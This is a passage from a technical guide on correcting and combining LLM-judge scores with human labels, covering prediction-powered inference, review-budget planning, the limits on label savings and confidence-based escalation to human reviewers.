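| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

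Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put Qwen ahead, and applying one correction to both models widened that false lead. Calibrating each model separately took twice as many labels and removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. A prediction-powered method, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 14 points.

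In biology, the judges rejected Gemma's correct answers much more often than Qwen's. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma 4 showed almost the same gap, so a team can't assume that a judge will favour models from its own family. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since a model can choose the right letter after incomplete reasoning. A judge would be right to reject that reasoning, but the answer key would count the rejection as an error.

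Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference, ΔJ, is close to zero. In biology, ΔJ clearly differed from zero. In maths, the intervals for ΔJ included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a difference between two nearly equal models. An interval that includes zero therefore does not prove that systems can safely share a correction, especially when their performance is close.

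Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. It overestimated both by about 39 points, so the difference was almost exactly right.

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reports that use a judge:

1. State what the score estimates, whether it is corrected, and how.
2. Distinguish scores for one system from comparisons between systems.
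3. Describe the calibration set and its size, and justify any sharing between systems.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of uncertainty they include.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report ΔJ with its interval.
7. Make weaker claims when J is low or ΔJ is large, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

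Differences within a single system can cause similar problems. For example, a judge may be more lenient towards long answers. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating its error rates separately for long and short answers, correcting each group's scores and then combining the results. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts the judge's confidence across many groups at once, including answers from its own model family. In tests on pairs of answers, this reduced bias and improved the judge's predictions, even for groups the researchers had not specified.

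### Constrained maximum likelihood

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if people labelled a random sample of the system's outputs, those labels are also direct evidence of the system's pass rate. In the earlier example, people labelled 120 of 200 outputs good, which suggests a pass rate near 60% even without the judge's scores.

Maximum likelihood uses both kinds of evidence. It finds the values of θ, q₁ and q₀ that make the observed counts most probable, by maximising

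ℓ = n₁₁ log(θq₁) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − q₁)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − q₀)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)q₀) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

Of the outputs that people labelled good, the judge passed n₁₁ and failed n₁₀. Of those they labelled bad, it passed n₀₁ and failed n₀₀. Of the outputs that only the judge graded, it passed N₁ and failed N₀. The symbol p is the expected score from the start of this section.

With the weak judge, this method would narrow the interval from ±9.3 to about ±5.5 points, which is better than the ±6.8 from human labels alone. With the strong judge, it would give about ±3.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference on Chatbot Arena data with only 40 to 50 labels per comparison. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing, while the maximum-likelihood intervals were 27 to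 30 points wide.

If the team knew the weak judge's error rates exactly, the interval would shrink further, to about ±3.1 points. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to gain some of this precision by limiting the error rates the method may consider. They calculate a 75% credible interval for each rate from the human labels, then search only within those bounds. For the weak judge, the bounds would be about 86% to 92% for sensitivity and 64% to 75% for specificity. With fewer labels, the bounds are wider and constrain the estimate less.

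The bounds come from the same labels, so they add no new information. They keep the estimated error rates from being extreme when labels are scarce, at the risk of some bias. Each 75% interval has roughly a one in four chance of missing the true rate. When most outputs are good, an error in sensitivity does more harm than an equal error in specificity. At a pass rate of 80%, its effect is about four times as large.

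In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the data into groups, about as much as 10% more labels would. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only fixed error rates, not bounds calculated from the same labels. Their experiments measure average error, not how often a confidence interval contains the true pass rate.

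Maximum likelihood, with or without bounds, needs human labels from a random sample of outputs from the system being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from another system, or from a batch with a different pass rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same. Maximum likelihood is therefore usually the better choice for a team with fresh, random labels. If the labels come from elsewhere, the Rogan–Gladen correction may be the only one of the two methods that works, but the team still needs some labels from the system being evaluated to check the judge's error rates.

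### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the reviewers make mistakes, the estimated sensitivity and specificity measure how well the judge agrees with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. The corrected score then estimates the share of outputs that the reviewers would have passed. Suppose 60% of outputs are good, and the reviewers pass all of those plus a fifth of the bad ones. They would pass 68% of outputs, and the corrected score would also be about 68%, however many outputs they labelled.

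A team that knows its reviewers' error rates can correct for them too, provided the reviewers and the judge make mistakes independently. Independence is unlikely if both tend to miss the same confident errors. It is also unlikely if reviewers see the judge's verdict before labelling, as they did in the catalogue study, because the verdict can anchor their labels.

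## How many human reviews can a judge replace?

A team can estimate what share of its outputs are good by having people review a random sample. Adding an LLM judge's ratings can give the same precision with fewer reviews, and the reduction depends mainly on how well the judge predicts human ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for planning this, and an example in which 65 reviews and 2,000 judge ratings are as informative as 200 reviews alone. Many judges predict human ratings less well than that example assumes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can at best halve the number of reviews.

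### Two-stage sampling

Kim criticises teams that check a judge against a few human ratings, find acceptable agreement and then report only the judge's scores. Two-stage sampling keeps the human ratings in the analysis. The judge rates all N outputs, then people rate a random n of them. The target is still the average rating people would give, and the judge's ratings only help to estimate it.

Suppose the customer-service company's judge passes 85% of the 10,000 answers in the log (an illustrative figure). On the 400 answers that people reviewed, the judge passed 84% and the reviewers 80%. The company can take the judge's 85% and subtract the four points by which the judge was too generous, which gives 81%. Statisticians have called this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) since 2023. In symbols, it is

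θ̂ = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the judge's rating of output i and yᵢ is the human rating. The sum of mᵢ covers all N outputs, and the sum of differences covers only the n that people reviewed.

Kim uses a more general version, the doubly robust estimator, which allows some outputs a higher chance of review than others:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [mᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)]

Here πᵢ is the chance that people review output i, and δᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. An output with a one-in-ten chance of review stands in for ten outputs, so its difference counts ten times. If every output has the same chance, n/N, the formula reduces to PPI.

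The name comes from research on missing data, where analysts often don't know why some values are missing. They model both the missing values and the chance of observing each one, and the estimator works if either model is correct. In two-stage sampling, the team knows each output's chance of review because it sets that chance itself, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that basic PPI lacks this double protection because it assumes that every output had the same chance of review. If the reviewers had picked answers that looked odd, the company's 81% could be wrong.

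A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. The usual remedy, known as PPI++, gives the judge's ratings a weight λ between 0 and 1. For the company, the estimate becomes

80% + λ × (85% − 84%)

The judge passed slightly fewer answers in the sample than in the whole log, so the sample was probably a little worse and the estimate should rise, but by less than a full point because the judge is only a rough guide. In the company's sample, 90% of the answers the judge passed were good, compared with 25% of those it failed. The difference between these two rates gives the best weight, about 0.65, which raises the estimate to 80.7%.

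PPI++ gives a 95% interval of about ±3.2 points, compared with ±3.9 for the 400 reviews alone and ±5.4 for the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same judge and labels. PPI++ does better because it starts from the reviewers' average and uses the judge to refine it. Chen and colleagues analyse both approaches within one theory, in which the best estimator depends on the average human label for each judge verdict, as the weight of 0.65 does here.

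Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a simulated example in which the method reverses a conclusion. A student uses 60 practice interviews to test whether new style rules improve an AI system's written feedback, which is scored out of 25. The judge favours long feedback, and the rules make the feedback shorter. By the judge's scores alone, the new version is 0.08 points worse. After the student scores 15 pieces of feedback from each version, the corrected estimate is that the new version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5 points. The judge's agreement with the student had looked excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

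### The planning formula

The formula measures the judge's quality by ρ², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge can predict. It equals the square of the correlation between human ratings and the judge's predictions of them. For the company's judge, the correlation is 0.60, so ρ² is 0.36.

To derive the formula, suppose that every output has the same chance of review, π = n/N, and rewrite the estimator as

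θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ + (1/N) Σ (δᵢ/π − 1)(yᵢ − mᵢ)

The average of yᵢ is what the team would get if people reviewed everything. If σ² is the variance of human ratings, this average has variance σ²/N. The rest of the expression is the error from reviewing only a sample. The factor (δᵢ/π − 1) averages zero and has variance (1 − π)/π, while the judge's prediction errors have variance σ²(1 − ρ²). The total is therefore

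Var(θ̂) = (σ²/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)]

If the team used human reviews alone, n* of them would give a variance of σ²/n*. Setting the two equal and cancelling σ² gives Kim's planning formula:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)]

Replacing π with n/N simplifies it to

1/n* = ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n

Collecting more judge ratings shrinks only the ρ²/N term. Even if that term falls to zero, the team still needs n = n*(1 − ρ²) reviews, because only human review can measure the part of human ratings that the judge fails to predict.

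In Kim's example, the team wants the precision of 200 human reviews, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 outputs. Solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N) = 60 / 0.93 ≈ 65

The team would need at least 60 human reviews however many outputs the judge rated, so having it rate millions more would save only five reviews. If the judge rated just 400 outputs, the team would need 93. The table shows how many reviews the team would need with different judges, keeping n* at 200 and N at 2,000.

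| Correlation with people | ρ² | Human reviews needed | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.60 (the company's judge) | 0.36 | 133 | 128 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.84 | 0.70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 22 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.7 sounds strong, but its square is only 0.49, so it saves slightly less than half the reviews.

Arawjo uses the same formula in a different form, to calculate how many human reviews a given set of labels is worth once the judge is added:

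effective reviews = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With the judge, the company's 400 human labels are worth about 610. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge made human labels worth about 1.5 times as many at a ρ² of 0.4 and 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. For pass-or-fail verdicts in these simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to about 0.43. The company's judge has a kappa of 0.59, so it falls just short of the recommended minimum.

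### Uncertainty in the plan

A team has to guess ρ² before it collects the labels, usually from a small pilot. If the guess is too high, the team will plan too few reviews. For example, if it assumes 0.7 and collects 65 reviews but the true value is 0.5, those reviews will be worth about 126, not the planned 200. A pilot of 30 outputs that gives a ρ² of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85, assuming roughly normal ratings. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. At 0.47, the team would need 112 reviews.

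The pilot outputs should also be separate from the ones in the final estimate. If a team adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches certain labels, then measures the judge's errors on those same labels, it will underestimate the errors. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with house prices, where using the same data to train a prediction model and to correct it made the confidence intervals too narrow.

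Very small samples cause other problems. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed ratings, PPI++ improves on n human labels only if the judge's correlation with human ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.19 for 30 labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random labels for each system and reports no corrected results below 15. If the judge happens to match every human label in a small sample, the correction treats it as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

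Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, Kim's formula treats the human ratings as correct.

### Reviewing some groups more than others

A judge may predict people's judgments well on one kind of output and badly on another, as Kumar and colleagues found with empathic communication. Kim therefore considers dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and having people review a larger share of the outputs in groups where the judge predicts poorly.

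Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, an easy one with a ρ² of 0.8 and a hard one with a ρ² of 0.3. The team again wants the precision of 200 reviews. In the best plan, people review 94 outputs, 33 from the easy group and 61 from the hard one. A poor plan needs 195 reviews for the same precision, 150 from the easy group and 45 from the hard one.

Stratifying saves much less than this comparison suggests, because few teams would concentrate their reviews on the group the judge already predicts well. By Kim's formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so the best plan saves only seven. In the cases Kim studied, the largest saving over equal rates was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%.

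The savings are small because the best review rate rises only with the square root of 1 − ρ², the share of variation the judge doesn't explain. That share is 3.5 times as large in the hard group, but people should review that group only about 1.9 times as often. If the team has to estimate ρ² separately for each group from a few dozen labels, errors in those estimates could cancel the savings.

### The factor-of-two limit

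Dorner and colleagues ask how much any correction method could save when a judge grades a new system that may be better than the judge itself. Their main theorem covers pass-or-fail verdicts from both people and judge, with human labels on a random sample. Let b be the true share of good outputs, and let agreement be the share of the judge's verdicts that match the truth. If

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

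then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased estimator that combines the labels with the judge's verdicts can do better than doubling the number of labels. A team that would need 200 reviews without a judge needs at least 100 with one.

The condition compares the judge's accuracy with the system's. This comparison makes most sense when grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a judge without the answer key has to solve each question itself.

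The proof starts with the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimators. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI with the best weight reaches this minimum for pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge can therefore multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many outputs it grades. They then search for the judge that maximises ρ² while satisfying the condition.

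The best such judge catches every bad output and makes all its mistakes by failing good ones. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge is also right 900 times. If the judge catches all 100 bad answers, its 100 mistakes are all good answers that it failed, so a person would reject only half of the answers it fails. Here ρ² is 0.44, and using the judge is equivalent to having at most 1.8 times as many human labels. As both the system and the judge approach perfect accuracy, ρ² approaches 0.5 and the factor approaches 2.

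Many judges that meet the condition are much less useful than this. A judge that passes everything also judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but its ρ² is zero, so it saves no reviews.

On yes-or-no questions, a judge is also of little use when the system correctly answers every question the judge would, and more. Whenever the system is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer, so it marks the mistake as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that, in this case, adding the judge makes a set of human labels worth at most 1.125 times as many human labels used alone.

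If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system, the limit rises, to 4 with half as many mistakes and to 8 with a quarter as many. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts helps somewhat, but a similar theorem shows that PPI's factor is still at most 2 when the judge is no better than the system.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human reviews needed on three benchmarks, using leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The factor was often well below 2, and reached 2 or more only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below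 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

The limit also held when MMLU was split into its 57 subjects. A judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some subjects, but GPT-4 did not exceed a factor of 2 in any subject when judging two better models. Claude exceeded that factor in only 6 subjects when judging GPT-4, a weaker model.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also reports that a judge only slightly reduces the number of human labels needed to measure human preferences. In a set of 5,360 comparisons, the judge's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ was only marginally more precise than human labels alone. A method that first learned which comparisons the judge was likely to get right did significantly better.

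### Why Kim's example saves more

Kim's example reduces the number of human reviews from 200 to 65, a factor of about 3.1, while Dorner and colleagues put the maximum at 2. The two results are consistent because they assume different values of ρ². Kim assumes 0.7, which allows a factor of up to 3.3, while Dorner and colleagues' condition limits ρ² to at most 0.5. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Kim's example therefore requires a judge that is more accurate than the system it grades.

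A judge can be more accurate than the system it grades and still have a low ρ². The company's judge is right on 88% of answers and its chatbot on 80%, but ρ² is only 0.36. An unchanged judge can also become less useful as the system improves, as the table shows for the strong judge from the earlier examples, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%.

| Share of outputs that are good | ρ² | Most that each human label can be worth |
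|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 5.1 labels |
| 80% | 0.73 | 3.7 labels |
| 90% | 0.61 | 2.5 labels |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1.8 labels |
| 99% | 0.14 | 1.2 labels |

When nearly all outputs are good, most of the ones the judge flags as bad are actually good, so its verdicts predict little of the remaining variation in quality. A team that measured ρ² on an early prototype should measure it again before planning reviews of the finished product.

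Some judges reach values like Kim's. Singh and colleagues' judge graded against criteria that state the expected answer. Its reported error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.84 if 70% of the criteria were met, which would make each human label worth about six without the judge. The theorem covers only pass-or-fail human verdicts, so its limit doesn't apply when people rate on a scale. Two-thirds of the models that Han, Titericz and colleagues tested had a ρ² of at least 0.64, but they were compared with the average of three people's scores, which is probably easier to predict than one person's.

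### Spending a fixed budget

Kim's formula gives many combinations of human reviews and judge ratings with the same precision. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out which is cheapest. If a human review costs h and a judge rating costs j, and the team has converted the judge's ratings into predictions of human ones, the best share of outputs for people to review is

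π = √[(j/h) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

At the earlier illustrative prices of $3 per human review and $0.01 per LLM judgment, a ρ² of 0.7 means having humans review 3.8% of outputs, or about one in 26. Kim's plan of 65 human reviews for 2,000 outputs is close to this. It costs $215, compared with $600 for 200 human reviews.

The $385 saving does not cover the $1,200 that the team in the earlier example spent setting up its judge. The team would need four evaluations to recover that money, or seven with the company's weaker judge. Each evaluation needs its own human reviews, but the $215 already includes their cost. A team that wants a single estimate of moderate precision may therefore do better to pay for the 200 reviews.

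*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a simple way to check a budget after the fact. The share of the uncertainty that comes from having too few human labels should equal the share of the money spent on them. In one of its analyses, with 1,000 prompts and 50 expert labels, about 90% of the uncertainty came from the labels, and the study concluded that 50 was too few. That conclusion depends on prices, because at $3 per label and one cent per judge rating, labels would take 94% of the money and 50 would be about right.

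Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a policy that sends the expensive rater more of the outputs the judge is uncertain about, then weights the results to keep the average unbiased. On one Chatbot Arena comparison, it needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reach a given precision. However, the expensive rater there was Gemini 1.5 Flash, polled ten times, not a person, and the researchers had set the policy using data from other comparisons. Savings were smaller when they had to label 200 examples first. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing uncertain outputs was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the judge's uncertainty varied little between outputs.

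When several judges are available, the best choice depends on the budget. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, started with 250 labelled examples and let an algorithm decide how often to use each judge. On Chatbot Arena votes, the algorithm relied on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on small budgets and combined it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on larger ones. Pro alone was never the best option, because it cost more and its verdicts correlated no better with people's. On a test of mathematical proofs, letting the judge reason for longer improved its correlation with the correct labels but did not generally reduce its bias, so correcting that bias would still require labels.

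*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas by choosing, under one budget, which judges score each output and which outputs humans label. In some tests, its confidence intervals were narrower than those from a single predictor, but the gains varied with prices and error patterns. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) divides a budget among judges without any human labels. This can reduce random variation in the judges' scores, but it cannot correct a bias they all share.

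A team also cannot phase out human review as its judge ratings accumulate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings that update as new votes arrive, and proves that reliable inference requires continuing to sample human feedback unless the judge is perfect. With a better judge, the platform can sample less often.

### Averages and single verdicts

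All these savings apply to averages, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are good. With 400 reviews and its judge, the company can estimate that share as precisely as it could with about 610 reviews alone. But at the error rates in its sample, the judge misjudges about 1,200 of the 10,000 answers, and the reviewers have found only 48 of those mistakes. The estimate accounts for the other 1,150 or so but doesn't show which answers they affect.

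A narrow interval is therefore no reason to let the judge approve refunds. Which answers people review also depends on the goal. To catch as many bad answers as possible, they would spend more of their time on the answers most likely to be wrong. But estimating an average also requires them to review some answers that the judge rated with high confidence, since those ratings may be wrong too.

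## Which outputs should be sent to a human?

A person should review a verdict when the harm the review can be expected to prevent exceeds its price. Let p be the chance that the verdict is wrong, d the harm a wrong verdict does, h the price of a review and r the share of errors that reviewers catch. The team should escalate when

p × r × d > h, or p > h / (r × d)

If a review costs $2, an error costs $20 and reviewers catch every error, the team should escalate any verdict with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 20%. (These prices, and the other prices for the company in this section, are illustrative.)

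In the customer-service company's sample, 32 of the 336 answers the judge passed were bad. That rate, 9.5%, is just under the threshold, so reviewing every pass would cost $672 and prevent at most $640 of harm. But some passes are riskier than others, and if the company could pick out the half that contained 28 of the 32 errors, it would spend $336 to prevent $560 of harm. Escalation therefore saves money only if the team can estimate each output's risk of error.

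The two kinds of error may also have different costs. The judge is wrong more often when it fails an answer than when it passes one, and 16 of the 64 answers it failed were good. But if a wrong fail only makes someone rewrite a good answer for $3, reviewing a failed answer costs $2 and saves $0.75 on average. A company that sent people only the failed answers would catch only the cheaper errors and miss every bad answer that the judge passed.

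### A cost-based policy in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a cost-based policy for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule. Most of the content comes from users rather than AI systems, but the policy faces the same choice between trusting the model's verdict and paying for a human review.

For each verdict, their system records the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, its stated confidence, and whether it labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. A regression trained on labelled examples uses these signals to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. If that probability is below a threshold, the system sends the verdict to a human. The researchers chose the threshold to minimise cost on separate data. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost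 of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the business a company loses when undetected errors drive customers away.

GPT-4o mini made 150 errors on about 900 text items, and the researchers had fixed that number of errors in advance. They report an expected cost of $38 for their policy, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict and $132 for using the best single measure of uncertainty. Their policy sent 148 items to a human, compared with 331 under the single measure.

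The reported saving is too large because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error, then subtracts that cost as a credit. The published figures imply that the policy caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Charging once for each review and once for each missed error gives a total of about $123, only 3% less than trusting everything. The same recalculation shows no clear saving for the other six models on these items.

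The saving is small because a review costs 64% as much as an error. Escalation therefore saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated verdicts are wrong, and here about 68% were. With a $2 review and a $20 error, the same 148 escalations would cut the total cost from $3,000 to about $1,300. The policy was also more selective than the single measure, which caught about as many errors but required more than twice as many reviews.

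### Trust or Escalate

Many teams can't put a price on an error. They can instead choose an error rate they are willing to accept, and let the judge decide only as many cases as that rate allows. This approach is called selective evaluation. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for pairwise comparison that comes with a statistical guarantee:

1. **Estimate confidence with simulated annotators.** The prompt shows the judge a few comparisons, typically five, with one person's preferences, then asks it to judge a new pair. The system repeats this with examples from several people, again typically five, and averages the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. The higher average is the judge's confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.
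2. **Collect a calibration set.** People label a random sample of comparisons, 500 in the main tests, and the judge labels the same ones.
3. **Bound the disagreement.** For a given confidence threshold, the system counts the calibration items the judge would accept and how many of those verdicts contradict the human majority. It then calculates an exact upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, with 90% confidence.
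4. **Lower the threshold.** The system starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the target.
5. **Apply the threshold to new cases.** The system accepts verdicts above the threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model, which has its own threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement and the judge would accept 100 calibration items. With five disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With six, the limit is 10.3% and the threshold fails, even though the judge agreed with people on 94% of the sample, because the limit allows for chance variation in a small sample.

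Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries of online posts, using Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in that order. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, accepting every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accepting verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
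| GPT-4 Turbo, using the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold that barely meets the target on the calibration set misses it on new data about half the time. Trust or Escalate met the target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with its 90% confidence level, and covered only two percentage points fewer comparisons than such a threshold. The two cheaper models supplied more than half of its verdicts.

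Simulated annotators raise the cost. On chatbot comparisons with an 85% target, using five annotators cost 2.8 times as much per comparison as a single GPT-4 call. Using one annotator cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 call, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

The system passes cases to stronger models, not to people. It gave no verdict on about 44% of the summary comparisons, and sending all of those to reviewers could easily cost more than the rest of the project. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so a team using current ones should expect verdicts on a different share of comparisons, though the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is the judge.

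The method depends on the calibration set being a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will evaluate. In one test, Jung and colleagues calibrated on outputs from some chatbots and applied the thresholds to outputs from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but other changes, such as a new topic or policy, could make it miss them more often. Coverage also depends on how steadily agreement falls as confidence falls, because the search stops at the first threshold that fails.

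The guarantee limits the average error rate among accepted verdicts, whereas the break-even rule applies to each verdict. Suppose 900 accepted verdicts have a 5% error rate and another 100 have a 50% error rate. The average is 9.5%, which meets a 10% limit, but reviewing the 100 risky verdicts would cost $200 and prevent up to $1,000 of harm. A team that knows its costs should therefore use the guarantee as a minimum standard and still send risky verdicts to a human, even when the average is within the limit.

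### More coverage, weaker guarantees

The exact bound is cautious, so it rejects some verdicts that a team could safely accept. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept more verdicts by weakening the guarantee. For a target error rate α, their threshold has to satisfy

errors ≤ α × accepted verdicts − 1

on the calibration set. With a 10% target and 100 accepted items, this allows nine errors, where Trust or Escalate allows five. In return, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. In tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual calibration sets probably led to rates above 10%.

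SCOPE also estimates confidence differently, by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the probability that answer A is better. If the judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so the estimated confidence is low even though either call alone would look fairly confident. Coverage at the 10% target ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons.

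The table shows how well different signals separated right verdicts from wrong ones in the two studies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence signal | GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval (Jung and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench (*SCOPE*) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the judge | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the chosen verdict | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.72 | 0.60 |
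| Probability averaged over both orders | – | 0.78 |

Simulated annotators did better than the judge's plain probabilities in one study and worse in the other, so a team should compare signals on its own calibration set. Averaging over both orders needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Stated confidence was nearly useless in both studies, but newer models can do much better. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to state a probability for each possible label, the resulting confidence scored 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

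A judge's confidence is also harder to interpret when it selects the best of many answers. When ten answers share the probability, a top probability of 30% could mean a clear favourite or little more than a guess. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the decision in two. It first draws up a shortlist with at least a 90% chance of containing the answer people prefer. It then accepts the judge's choice only if that choice leads the rest of the shortlist by a margin set using calibration data. If accepted choices are right at least 90% of the time when the shortlist contains the preferred answer, they agree with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time overall. This assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the preferred answer when the judge is confident. The researchers support this assumption with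 experiments but do not prove it.

With ten candidates, the open model GPT-OSS-120B covered 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in at least 95% of splits. A one-stage version covered 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits. However, some of the one-stage results are inconsistent. With Llama 3 8B on summaries, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet 54% of splits reportedly exceeded 81%. With those figures, the share could not be more than about a third. The two-stage method's advantage is therefore uncertain.

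### Other steps before human review

A judge is sometimes unsure because it lacks a fact, and looking it up is cheaper than asking a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues had a judge accept or reject an answer from memory when the judge was confident enough. Otherwise, the system searched the web, added the top three results to the prompt and asked again. If the judge was still too uncertain, it abstained. The researchers used a calibration set to choose the threshold for each step.

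With a 20% limit on errors, search raised coverage for one judge, Qwen3 8B, from 7% to 82% on a set of questions from Google users. When the same judge graded answers from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B, coverage rose less, from 22% to 47%. Search also increased the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of answers.

Allowing one wrong verdict in five is lenient. With a 10% limit, the same judge covered only 2% of Qwen3 8B's answers to these questions, and with a 5% limit it covered almost none. The verdicts were also checked against labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. Strictly, the guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main results come from searching many pairs of thresholds. The observed error rate still stayed within the limit in every configuration.

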